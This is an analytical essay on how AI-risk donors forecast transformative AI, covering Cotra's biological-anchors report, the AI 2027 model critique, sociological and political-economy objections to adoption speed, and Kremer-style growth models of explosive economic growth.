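No data can show which row is right. Davidson's 2021 report on the history of technology used a more careful version of this rule and still produced estimates from 1% to 18% for the probability of human-level AI by 2036. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the same objection to estimates of extinction, arguing that there is no group of similar past cases to count.

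### From the human brain to a training budget

Cotra's 2020 report, often called "Bio Anchors", is a good test of this view because she published her assumptions in detail. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that she used the date when enough compute would become affordable as a proxy for when transformative AI would arrive.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, measured compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. She started from an estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much. From the design of existing models, she inferred that it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Larger models need more training examples, and she took the rate of increase from existing models too. The main estimate then multiplies three quantities:

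*training compute = compute per second × seconds per example × number of examples*

The middle quantity, which Cotra called the horizon length, is roughly how long the model must work before anyone can tell whether it did well. It might be a second if predicting the next word is good enough practice, or several years if the model has to learn whole new skills the way people do. Cotra found every value in that range plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. A year has about 30 million seconds, so this one input can change the answer more than ten-million-fold. Her median estimates for a brain-sized network ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP.

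Cotra added three other comparisons. The first used the roughly 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain does in 32 years, which she multiplied by a thousand, "somewhat arbitrarily", because machines learn less efficiently than children. The second was evolution, for which she assumed that the average ancestor was about as clever as a nematode, a tiny worm. With 10²¹ of them alive at a time, each doing 10,000 FLOP a second, the total over 10¹⁶ seconds is 10⁴¹ FLOP. The third used the 750 megabytes of information in the human genome as a guide to the number of parameters. She then weighted the possibilities.

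| Possibility | What training would take | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | What a brain does while growing up, adjusted upward | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Examples lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | Long examples, but far fewer parameters | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Examples lasting hours or days | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Examples lasting months or years | 15% |
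| Evolution | What all animal brains have done since the first neurons | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | 10% |

The weights are judgments, and Cotra wrote that they depend on intuitions that differ from person to person. She gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon network, or something that needs less computation, would be enough, but could see someone else saying one in three.

### From a training budget to a year

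The lifetime and evolution figures for required compute differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. The gap looks much smaller when the figures are converted to dates, because available compute grows exponentially. If effective compute (the amount available, adjusted for better algorithms) grows 3.6-fold a year, it grows by a factor of 10¹⁷ in about 31 years. A reader who sees only the dates can easily miss how little anyone knew about the compute required.

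The assumed growth rate mattered more than the comparison with worms. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander used a later review of the inputs to Cotra's model to explain why its median now looks about 20 years too late. Cotra was close on spending and chip prices, but she assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. As a result, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had assumed. At the actual rate, it grows by a factor of a trillion in under 12 years rather than about 22.

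Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was one study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She used a lower rate because she thought progress on a transformative task would be slower.

By contrast, the strange comparisons with worms and genomes hardly affected the result. Alexander notes that the extremes cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon network would barely change the date. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had earlier identified the real weakness, which was that Cotra entered core variables such as algorithmic efficiency as single values rather than ranges. Her final distribution spanned most of a century but was still too narrow because it treated one of the least researched inputs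 as nearly certain. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median.

### How a draft came to stand for a date

When Cotra posted *Draft report on AI timelines* in September 2020, she warned that many inputs weren't settled and asked people not to share its key graphics widely. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gives the report's results as roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. A median is only the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.

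The median was the easiest part of Cotra's forecast to repeat. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review, still gave three points: 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Four years later the same blog described the "headline prediction" as a date around the 2050s. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had long expected AI sooner, cited the 30-year median as evidence that Open Philanthropy had held bad beliefs about timing and had let them control its funding. The median alone leaves out Cotra's estimate of about a one in seven chance of transformative AI within 16 years.

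In 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI to about 2040 and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%. This was partly because she changed her view of what "transformative" required. She had pictured a model able to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. The change was reasonable, but it shows that the choice of definition could move the forecast by about ten years.

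Her new numbers also fitted together awkwardly. She gave 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050, so the chance rises by nearly four percentage points a year in the late 2030s but by only one a year in the 2040s. When readers pointed this out, Cotra replied that the boom in AI spending could not last and that fast increases would become hard to sustain sometime in the 2040s or 2050s. One reader answered that her numbers made sense only if she was fairly sure the slowdown would come right around 2040. Cotra had also warned that the figures were likely to be volatile.

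### Ancient growth rates and AI 2027

Growth forecasts have a similar problem with old data. One argument for explosive growth is that growth has sped up over thousands of years as the world economy has become larger, so another acceleration would fit the pattern. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), by Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that population and output figures for most of that period are too speculative to show a smooth acceleration.

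The problem is worse for growth rates, because each one depends on the difference between two guesses. Published estimates collected by the US Census Bureau put world population at 1 million to 10 million in 10,000 BCE and 5 million to 20 million in 5000 BCE. Depending on which ends of the ranges are right, the population could have grown twentyfold or fallen by half, and a curve fitted to the midpoints doesn't show that uncertainty.

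Garfinkel thought the record was also compatible with a few separate jumps, such as the arrival of farming and the industrial revolution, each with its own causes. In that case, AI could still cause another jump, but history would give much less reason to expect one. His criticism does not affect the argument from growth theory, which depends on what AI could do in an economy, not on ancient population sizes.

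A more recent dispute was about a model of AI progress. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027. One of its supporting models used data from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. That length had been doubling every few months. The forecasters gave substantial weight to a version of the model in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

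A pseudonymous physicist, titotal, published a long critique in June 2025. The main objection was to the shape of this curve. If the first doubling takes *T* months, all the later ones together take:

*T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T*

If the first doubling took five months, the curve would have AI doing tasks of unlimited length within 50 months, whatever task length it started from. Starting from 15-minute tasks, AI would reach tasks that take a person a month in about 31 months. Starting from 15-second tasks, which are 60 times shorter, would add only about nine months. If every doubling took five months, it would add about two and a half years. So much of the forecast came from the choice of curve, though readers might have credited it to METR's measurements. The curve also fitted the record of earlier models poorly, according to the critique.

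Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted several of the criticisms and corrected the model, but he defended the idea that doublings could speed up, since someone who can do a year-long project, for example, may need few new skills to do a two-year one. In July 2025, he moved his median for AI that outperforms top experts from 2031 to 2033. The group later replaced the model. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median for a fully automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. The critique was right about the model, but it didn't show that AI progress would be slow.

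In a discussion under Ord's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning under uncertainty, a reader asked why *AI 2027* used that year when Kokotajlo's median forecast at publication was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. A co-author answered that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and that changing a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work. The other authors considered 2027 plausible enough. The reader worried that if 2027 passed quietly, the public would dismiss the whole warning.

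### Why organizations trust numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials adopt strict numerical methods when outsiders don't trust their discretion, which would explain why organizations use calculations that their own staff doubt. Porter compared French state engineers, whose high standing let them rely on their own judgment, with the US Army Corps of Engineers. Railroads, power companies and rival agencies contested the Corps's plans for dams and flood defenses, and the Corps responded with increasingly uniform rules for comparing costs and benefits.

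Porter's theory fits GiveWell well, since its founders started out distrusting foundations that kept their reasoning private. It fits Open Philanthropy less well, since that organization answered mainly to one couple and had few outsiders to satisfy. But its staff had to persuade one another. Someone who works on malaria can't easily judge an argument about neural networks, but can weigh a 10% chance of catastrophe against other uses of the money. The theory helps explain why such a number is useful inside an organization, whether or not it is accurate.

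Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues studied the people who produce these numbers in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024). An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. They qualitatively analyzed online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other in this community, whose members then carry its ideas into companies, universities and government.

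The history of Bio Anchors is consistent with that. The report grew out of Cotra's discussions with Amodei, now head of Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, both of whom advised Open Philanthropy at the time. She posted it for comment on a community forum instead of sending it to a journal. Her second opinion on algorithmic progress came from Christiano's summary of an older paper, which she had decided not to examine in detail. A reviewer from another field might have asked for more work on that input. However, Ahmed and colleagues had no comparison group, and academic economists also circulate drafts among people who know one another. People in a close community can share a mistake, but someone would have to check the forecast to find out whether it contains one.

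In September 2025, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), from AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit based in Berlin and Zurich that investigates how automated systems affect people, argued that mathematical language in moral and political debates hides ignorance about the future and appeals to powerful decision-makers because it seems clear. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp objected to treating surveys of expert opinion like the frequencies of repeated coin flips. They also objected to multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people, because no present harm can outweigh the result.

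Loi and colleagues' most useful point for donors is their suspicion that forecasters neglect long chains of events because short ones are easier to model. For example, human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could make countries less able to cooperate, which could leave them unable to stop a catastrophe. They acknowledged that the claim about forecasters needs empirical research. AlgorithmWatch is still willing to borrow forecasting methods, as long as the numbers don't replace concern for justice and autonomy.

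### Replies, and what they leave standing

Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most criticisms of the model. He thought that AI would almost certainly not develop in the way it assumed, and that compute was probably not the only obstacle. He compared it with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature, and said that Bio Anchors leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter. He used it to decide which probabilities would be hard to defend:

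| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's estimate | Estimates he could sympathize with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

These ranges are too wide to support the charge that Open Philanthropy's leaders believed in a single year. Karnofsky also explained how he reached 50%. He would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, which he would normally translate as 60% to 65%, but he lowered the figure because he thought the burden of proof was on people making such a large claim. A critic may find that judgment flimsy, but it would have been just as flimsy, and harder to dispute, if he had written only "mildly surprised" and given no number.

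A donor who won't estimate the chance of transformative AI still has to divide a budget, and the division implies something about that chance. This is the best reply to the claim that first-ever events have no probabilities. Alexander adds that a poor forecast of danger in 2050 could be too early or too late, so its weakness is no reason to feel safe until then. Bio Anchors was wrong mainly because its date was too late.

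Critics sometimes make forecasts too. Loi and colleagues call the path through democratic decline "comparably plausible" to catastrophe from misaligned AI. They give no figures, but they are still comparing subjective probabilities of two unprecedented events. Their moral argument does not depend on this forecast. Someone can hold that governments must protect people's rights now, whatever the odds of extinction. This is a disagreement about values, which a better growth model would not settle.

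These replies don't answer the criticisms of particular models. A wide final range can't make up for entering an important input as a single number, and publishing the assumptions only helps if somebody checks the ones that matter. The ranges also leave out whatever the forecaster chose not to model. Cotra did not try to include outside events that might halt AI research, such as strict regulation, so her distribution contains no estimate of how governments would respond. A donor could mistake such a range for all of the uncertainty.

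A donor deciding whether to work on AI at all could use any number in Karnofsky's table, but a donor deciding how fast to spend needs more precision. Suppose a donor had $20 billion in 2022 and wanted to spend it evenly before transformative AI arrived. Ignoring investment returns, Cotra's revision of the date from 2052 to 2040 would have raised the annual budget by two-thirds, from about $670 million to $1.1 billion.

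Donors can avoid some of this by planning for the whole range of possible arrival dates. Ord points out that even Kokotajlo, known for expecting AI soon, gives transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Ord judged that a book begun now had about a one-in-five chance of appearing too late to matter, so it would keep about 80% of its expected value. The uncertainty is therefore not a good reason to give up slow projects such as books or founding new research fields.

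## The view that sociology and political economy would change the answers

A growth model starts from what AI can do and calculates the effect on output, treating people mostly as workers and savers. Sociologists and political economists object that people also fight technologies that threaten their income, choose which ones to build, and invest according to what they expect. Many organizations also buy a new tool and then barely use it. Adding this behavior could change the dates and growth rates that AI risk donors relied on, or it could just make the models messier.

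### Owners and workers with something to lose

Ben Jones, a Northwestern University economist who reviewed Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth for Open Philanthropy, raised a clear version of the objection. He thought growth of 30% a year very unlikely, partly because it has no precedent and partly because of technical bottlenecks. He also gave a political reason. If productivity doubled every two and a half years, much equipment and training would soon become worthless. If something far faster replaced the airplane, for example, airplane owners and pilots would both lose, and they would probably try to stop it. Even at ordinary rates of growth, governments struggle with displaced workers and business owners who want protection.

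Jones pointed out that most people live in countries that have not managed to use existing technologies. Their consumption is between a fifth and a twentieth of that in the richest economies, and in some places a hundredth. "Governance often obstructs growth in the world," he wrote.

Davidson replied that professionals might keep the legal right to sign off on work while AI did most of it, and that places with looser rules would prosper and others would copy them. Jones was not persuaded, because he expected doctors and lawyers to resist and thought any part of the job that a person still had to do would be a bottleneck. He also doubted that governments would dismiss nearly all their workers, many of whom belong to powerful unions. Davidson then accepted that politics could delay growth significantly, but not that it could prevent explosive growth permanently.

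*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) briefly covered regulation in a list of possible bottlenecks that also included slow experiments and scarce materials. Davidson put the chance that a bottleneck would prevent 30% growth at less than 50%, but admitted to having spent "very little time thinking about this issue". The report's suggestions for further research end with the question of bottlenecks, and a political economist could have taken up the part about regulation.

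Economists had already found a way to measure this kind of resistance. In *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2009) reasoned that lobbies should matter most when a new technology threatens an established one, as steamships threatened sailing ships. They tested this on 20 technologies in 23 countries over two centuries and found that each institutional feature expected to make lobbying easier or harder had a larger effect on technologies with an older rival. They noted that the belief in political barriers had until then rested on anecdotes.

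The comparison is a good one because a country that is slow to adopt everything, perhaps because it is poor, would not produce this pattern. The implications for AI are less clear. Steamships threatened one industry, but AI threatens many occupations at once, so opposition to it could be very broad or too scattered to organize.

### Resistance inside a growth model

The simplest way to include resistance to AI in a growth model is to delay all the growth it predicts. If a law keeps AI out of most workplaces for 15 years and is then repealed, the growth curve shifts 15 years later but keeps the same shape and peak growth rate.

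Resistance could also make adoption slower once it has begun, and that does change the growth rate. Suppose that replacing most human labor would eventually make world output 100 times larger than it would otherwise have been. The figure is invented. If the gain arrives evenly over *T* years, on top of ordinary growth of 3%, then:

*annual growth = 1.03 × 100^(1/T) − 1*

| Years for adoption to spread | Annual growth of world output |
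|---|---|
| 10 | 63% |
| 20 | 30% |
| 30 | 20% |
| 47 | 14% |

In this example, growth is explosive if adoption takes 20 years or less. The last row uses a figure from another study by Comin and Hobijn, which covered 15 technologies in 166 countries. *Technology Adoption* (McCune, 2008) reports that the study found the average country adopted a technology 47 years after its invention, with wide variation. This figure measures the wait before adoption, not the time adoption takes to spread, so it only gives a sense of scale. Growth of 14% falls short of a researcher's definition of "explosive", but it would still be the fastest sustained growth in the history of the world economy, and the distinction would matter to few people living through it.

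Finally, voters or professional bodies might reserve some work for people indefinitely, which would cap output. The cap is lower when other goods are poorer substitutes for the protected ones. At the degree of substitutability that Davidson considered standard, output can grow by a factor of at most 1/*s*², where *s* is the share of tasks that people keep. If they keep half, output can quadruple, which would take a little over five years at 30% growth a year. If they keep a tenth, it can rise a hundredfold, which would take almost 18 years at the same rate. Jones assumed less substitutability, so that keeping half the tasks limits the total gain to 50%. Growth could therefore still be explosive for a while under a cap, though on Jones's figures the period would be too short to transform much.

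### When rivals gain from adopting

Growth modelers have a strong reply, which is that the rewards for removing a barrier to growth would be enormous. Davidson argued that one country doing so would be enough, because others would copy it or it would outgrow them until its economy made up most of the world's.

The second possibility takes longer than it may sound. If a country with 1% of world output grew at 30% a year while everyone else grew at 3%, it would take about 20 years to reach half of world output. A country that started with a quarter would need only about five. Both figures assume that other governments keep selling the country what it needs, including chips. Davidson's reply is a much stronger argument against permanent resistance than against a delay of two decades, which is a long time for a donor deciding how fast to spend.

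Copying might be quicker. From the late eighteenth century, Britain tried for decades to stop skilled workers and textile machinery from leaving, but smugglers took out both, and Britain had given up the bans by the 1840s. But poor countries have had strong reasons to copy rich ones for a century, and many still lag far behind.

The political economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), modeled when rulers block new technology because economic change could cost them power. Rulers rarely block it when they face strong political competition or feel secure. They are most likely to block it when they face little competition but change could still unseat them. A foreign threat makes blocking less attractive. The model therefore supports the growth modelers when states are rivals. It also gives donors something more specific to watch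 than "resistance", namely whether AI strengthens or weakens the people in charge.

The risk of catastrophe that worries some donors could remain high even if economic growth stayed low, because an AI company could run extremely capable systems in its own research department while hospitals, courts and schools refused to use them. Someone convinced by Jones should expect less economic disruption, but should also stop relying on economic statistics for an early warning.

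### Who decides what AI is for

The case for explosive growth assumes that companies build AI that replaces workers. Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson treat that as a choice. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they argue that the people who control investment and set the agenda decide which technologies get built, and that others share in the gains only when they have enough power to demand it. British factories became much more productive in the early decades of the industrial revolution, but wages rose very little. Workers' share improved later, when they had unions and votes and when newer industries created jobs as well as removing some.

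Whether companies build AI to assist workers or to replace them affects growth as well as fairness. A tool that makes every worker five times as productive raises output by at most a factor of five, because the extra output can't be used to add more workers. AI that replaces workers removes that limit, because a richer economy can build more AI, which raises output again. If companies mostly made tools for people to use, this loop would never start, and neither would the explosive growth it produces.

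Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021), in *How AI Fails Us*, argued that the dominant vision of AI favors copying human abilities over extending them, and tends to concentrate power and resources in an engineering elite. They are right about the aim, since OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It is less clear that anyone could change it. Acemoglu and Johnson want to reduce the tax advantage that machines and software have over wages in the United States, which would make replacing people less profitable. But if a replacement costs a hundredth of a salary, a modest tax change won't save the job, and a company that kept its workers would lose customers to competitors that replaced theirs.

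Their argument about who gains is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone stopping automation. World output could grow by 30% a year while most people's wages fell, and the growth rate alone would not show this.

### Forecasts as targets

In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Economists and forecasters usually treat Moore's law as a trend to extrapolate. Sociologists of technology have been more interested in how the industry used it. A company designing chipmaking machines has to know what its customers and other suppliers will have ready several years later, and from the 1990s the industry published shared roadmaps with dates for each step. Firms expected to lose to their competitors if they fell behind the schedule, so they spent what they needed to keep up. The sociologist Donald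 MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines* (1996), described such trends as self-fulfilling prophecies.

If AI works in the same way, publishing a forecast can do harm that its accuracy score doesn't measure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that transformative AI would arrive in 2050 if nobody expected it sooner, and that it arrives six months earlier for every year that people move up their expectations, because investors spend more. If a forecaster publishes a date of 2040 and people believe it, AI arrives in 2045. Reviewers would record an error of five years. The forecast would also have brought the danger five years closer, even though a donor had funded it to help prepare for that danger.

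Shared expectations can bring in money and engineers, but they can't ensure that a technology succeeds. In the 1960s many airlines reserved supersonic Concordes, but the plane was expensive to fly, and only the British and French national carriers bought any. A frightening forecast may also lead a government to slow development. Nobody has shown how much of the spending on AI since 2020 came from published forecasts and how much from products that people wanted to buy.

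The theory does raise a sharper question about how much independent evidence the forecasters had. Davidson supported Cotra's probabilities partly by noting that they were broadly consistent with a 2017 survey of AI experts. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), a paper on hype among AI researchers, cites the same survey in a passage on unfounded claims that human-level AI is near. The paper's doubts about what AI could do now look mistaken. But experts, forecasters and executives may agree partly because they read one another, and interviews could help show how often that happens.

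### When AI reaches a workplace

A growth model depends on the share of tasks that AI performs, which can be much lower than the share it is able to perform. Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina examined that gap in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), a field study of radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The departments used AI tools to help diagnose breast cancer and lung cancer and to estimate the age of children's bones. In all three, the AI's results often differed from the doctor's judgment and came without explanation, which left the doctor less certain. Radiologists in only one department regularly used the results in their final judgments. They had developed ways of questioning a result and comparing it with what they knew. In the other two departments, the tools were running but had little influence on the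 diagnosis.

A survey asking whether the hospital used AI would have recorded three adopters. The study covers one hospital and older tools, so "one in three" shouldn't be used as a model parameter. But it does show that purchases are a poor measure of use. This also matters to safety funders, because many proposed safeguards depend on a person checking what an AI system has done.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued more broadly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, use lags decades behind invention. One of their examples was a tool from the hospital software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

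By November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had joined Rishi Bommasani in founding a research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) chart views of AI on two axes: how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and how seriously they take the obstacles between a new capability and its effects. The three think AI executives mostly see the potential and ignore the obstacles. They put some of the industry's strongest critics in the same quadrant, because these critics try to keep society safe mainly by slowing capabilities. Others see the obstacles but want to preserve existing institutions. The missing quadrant is for people who take both the potential and the obstacles seriously.

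In drug development, for example, some people predict that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases, and others reply that clinical trials take years however fast AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues accept the reply but also want to ask whether regulators could make trials faster, for instance by testing more drugs in computer simulations. They would treat trial length as something people can change, whereas a growth model would often hold it fixed.

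Their central claim is that the pace of AI adoption will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on how fast capabilities improve. Researchers could test this by comparing fields where AI is equally able but the rules differ. If AI spreads just as slowly in lightly regulated work, institutions are probably not the main thing slowing it. Some evidence already counts against a general rule of slow adoption. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, faster than anyone can guard against the risks. That infrastructure includes power grids and water systems, where a failure would be dangerous.

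The claim is also weakest for the prospect that most worries AI risk donors, a company using AI to do AI research. Such a company needs no regulator's approval and has no outside customer to convince. Kapoor and colleagues take that prospect seriously and plan regular tests of it. As evidence that it hasn't fully arrived, they note that expert reviewers rejected papers written by leading AI agents, but this shows a limit on the agents' abilities and has little to do with institutions. Their view still has a practical consequence for donors, because they call resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI, the most neglected defense and want it to become central alongside work on the AI systems themselves.

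### AI as a social technology

Some social scientists dispute the idea of AI as an artificial worker. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), a paper in Science by a political scientist, a psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist, compares large models to markets, bureaucracies and print. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, leaving a lot out, and a large model similarly condenses what people have written. In their account, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants.

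On this view, a growth modeler should not count AI as additional workers. AI would help existing people learn and coordinate, and Farrell and colleagues think large models might be as important as print or markets. But it would not create a growing population of artificial researchers, so the main argument for explosive growth would fail.

A donor who accepted this would move money away from the risk of losing control of AI. Farrell and colleagues wrote that making models larger would not turn them into intelligent agents. AI companies have since built agents on top of large models, and the tests by Kapoor and colleagues depend on such agents existing. Farrell and Shalizi returned to the argument in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they call it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. This claim is easier to defend, because an agent can work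 for days on somebody's instructions without motives of its own. But it is less useful to a donor, because such an agent can still do great damage.

The political half of the 2025 paper does not depend on what large models are. Editors, libel law, deposit insurance and financial regulators helped limit the harm from earlier social technologies, but people inside and outside the industries involved had to work for them over long periods. Farrell and colleagues ask which groups can now organize around their interests. A funder could commission a study of this question in each industry.

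The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, wrote *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), also published in Science. They noted that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued that "only a sociotechnical approach", which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers of advanced AI. After a later workshop at Stanford, Lazar said that setting goals such as safety requires both deep technical work and an understanding of incentives and power, according to Stanford Ethics in Society.

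Few people would disagree with a sociotechnical approach to AI, so officials could adopt the word without changing what they fund. According to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, safety engineers have long worked this way. Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) cites similar language from the American standards agency in 2023 and the British government in 2024. The claim becomes useful when someone names a specific effect. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, for example, Brian Chen (2023) worried that a policy debate about "safe AI" would miss the decline in workers' power, which researchers can at least track.

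### What a donor could act on

These claims differ a good deal in how useful they would be to someone dividing a budget.

| Claim | How someone could measure it | Decision it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened owners and workers slow adoption | Adoption records, lobbying, licensing rules | How soon to expect economic disruption |
| Companies prefer AI that replaces workers | Research budgets, product plans, tax rules | Whether to fund tax and labor policy |
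| Published forecasts speed up investment | Interviews with people who set budgets, dated spending plans | Whether to publish a forecast or share it privately |
| Staff ignore AI tools or trust them too much | Long observation in workplaces | Which safeguards to rely on |
| AI is part of a wider social system | Not measurable in this form | None, until someone names an effect |

Research in sociology and political economy would probably not have changed Open Philanthropy's decision to work on AI. If a study of political resistance had halved Davidson's one-in-three estimate of the chance that human-level AI leads to explosive growth, the lower bound for this century would have fallen from 10% to 5%, which is still high enough to justify a large program. The research would have mattered more for timing and the choice of projects.

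Donors also didn't need to look far outside economics and computer science for some of this work, since Comin and Hobijn are economists and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are computer scientists. Fieldwork inside an AI company is harder to replace with research from those fields. Two years of it would probably cost a few hundred thousand dollars, about 1% of what Coefficient Giving has paid Epoch AI. The main obstacle would be getting the company to let the researcher in and allow publication. AI risk donors know many of the people who run these companies, so they may be better placed than other funders to ask.

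## Whether growth models support the claim of explosive growth

Standard growth models predict explosive growth if AI can do nearly everything that workers and researchers do. They predict much slower growth if people remain necessary for even a modest share of the work. The models can't show which case will occur.

### From people to ideas and back

Any number of people can use an idea at once. Two farmers need two plows, for example, but they can use the same method of plowing. A larger population has more potential inventors, and everyone can share what they invent. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) incorporates this into a model of a million years of history. Kremer wrote the paper on a graduate fellowship from the US National Science Foundation.

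The model starts with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output:

*Y = A × p^α × T^(1−α)*

Here *Y* is total output, *A* is the level of technology, *p* is the population and *T* is land. The exponent *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much labor matters compared with land. Land is fixed, so each extra person adds less output than the one before. Kremer assumed that the population rises until income per person falls back to the level at which population growth stops. Better technology therefore eventually raises the population but not income per person. If land's exponent is one-third, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people.

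The idea equation says how fast technology improves:

*growth rate of A = g × p*

where *g* is research productivity per person. Together, the two equations give:

*growth rate of p = g × p ÷ (1 − α)*

The population's growth rate is proportional to its size, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250. All the doublings together take 2,000 years, at which point the formula gives an infinite population.

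Kremer's data fit this roughly until the middle of the twentieth century. World population was growing by about 0.06% a year in 1 CE, when it was 170 million, by about 0.6% in 1800, when it was 900 million, and by 2% in 1960, when it was 3 billion. Kremer also compared regions that had no contact with one another for thousands of years. According to Davidson, the ranking of five such regions by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. Five regions can be ranked in 120 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. But large regions may also have had better land or more useful animals.

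Kremer acknowledged that research productivity depends on economic and political institutions, and that over short periods these may matter more than population. So his model includes what political economists study, but only through the single number *g*.

### Why growth stopped speeding up

Around 1880, people in the richer countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose. New ideas still made them richer but no longer led to many more people, which broke the feedback loop between ideas and population. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, notes that world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had extrapolated the old pattern and, apparently as a joke, predicted an infinite population on Friday, November 13, 2026, a date that has now passed.

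Economists had to change the idea equation to explain why growth then stayed steady. In Kremer's simple version, a bigger population always means faster growth, but the rich countries added people and researchers throughout the twentieth century without speeding up. Charles Jones proposed a more general version, which can be written as:

*growth rate of A = g × R^λ ÷ A^φ*

*R* is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The exponent *λ* measures how much faster progress gets when more of them work at once, and is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent *φ* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. If *φ* is above zero, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Growth stays constant only if the number of researchers keeps rising:

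*growth rate of A = (λ ÷ φ) × growth rate of R*

The ratio *λ ÷ φ* is the return to research. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses an estimate of 0.32 for the American economy. At that value, technology improves by about 1% a year if research effort grows by 3% a year.

The same equation implies stagnation if population growth stops and nothing replaces the missing researchers. This is one reason Davidson thought stagnation this century was more likely than explosive growth.

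### How AI workers could restore the loop

Davidson uses laptops to explain the effect of AI. The first billion new laptops would make people more productive, but after ten billion, another billion would make little difference because nobody would be free to use them. If AI systems could do any work that a person can do on a laptop, the economy could build more workers as well as more laptops. New ideas would then lead to more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

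Erdil and Besiroglu, who were both at Epoch AI, describe such an economy with a simpler production function:

*Y = A × K^β*

*K* is the stock of everything the economy can build, including the computers that run AI workers, and *β* measures how much output rises with it. They show that growth accelerates if:

*λ ÷ φ + β > 1*

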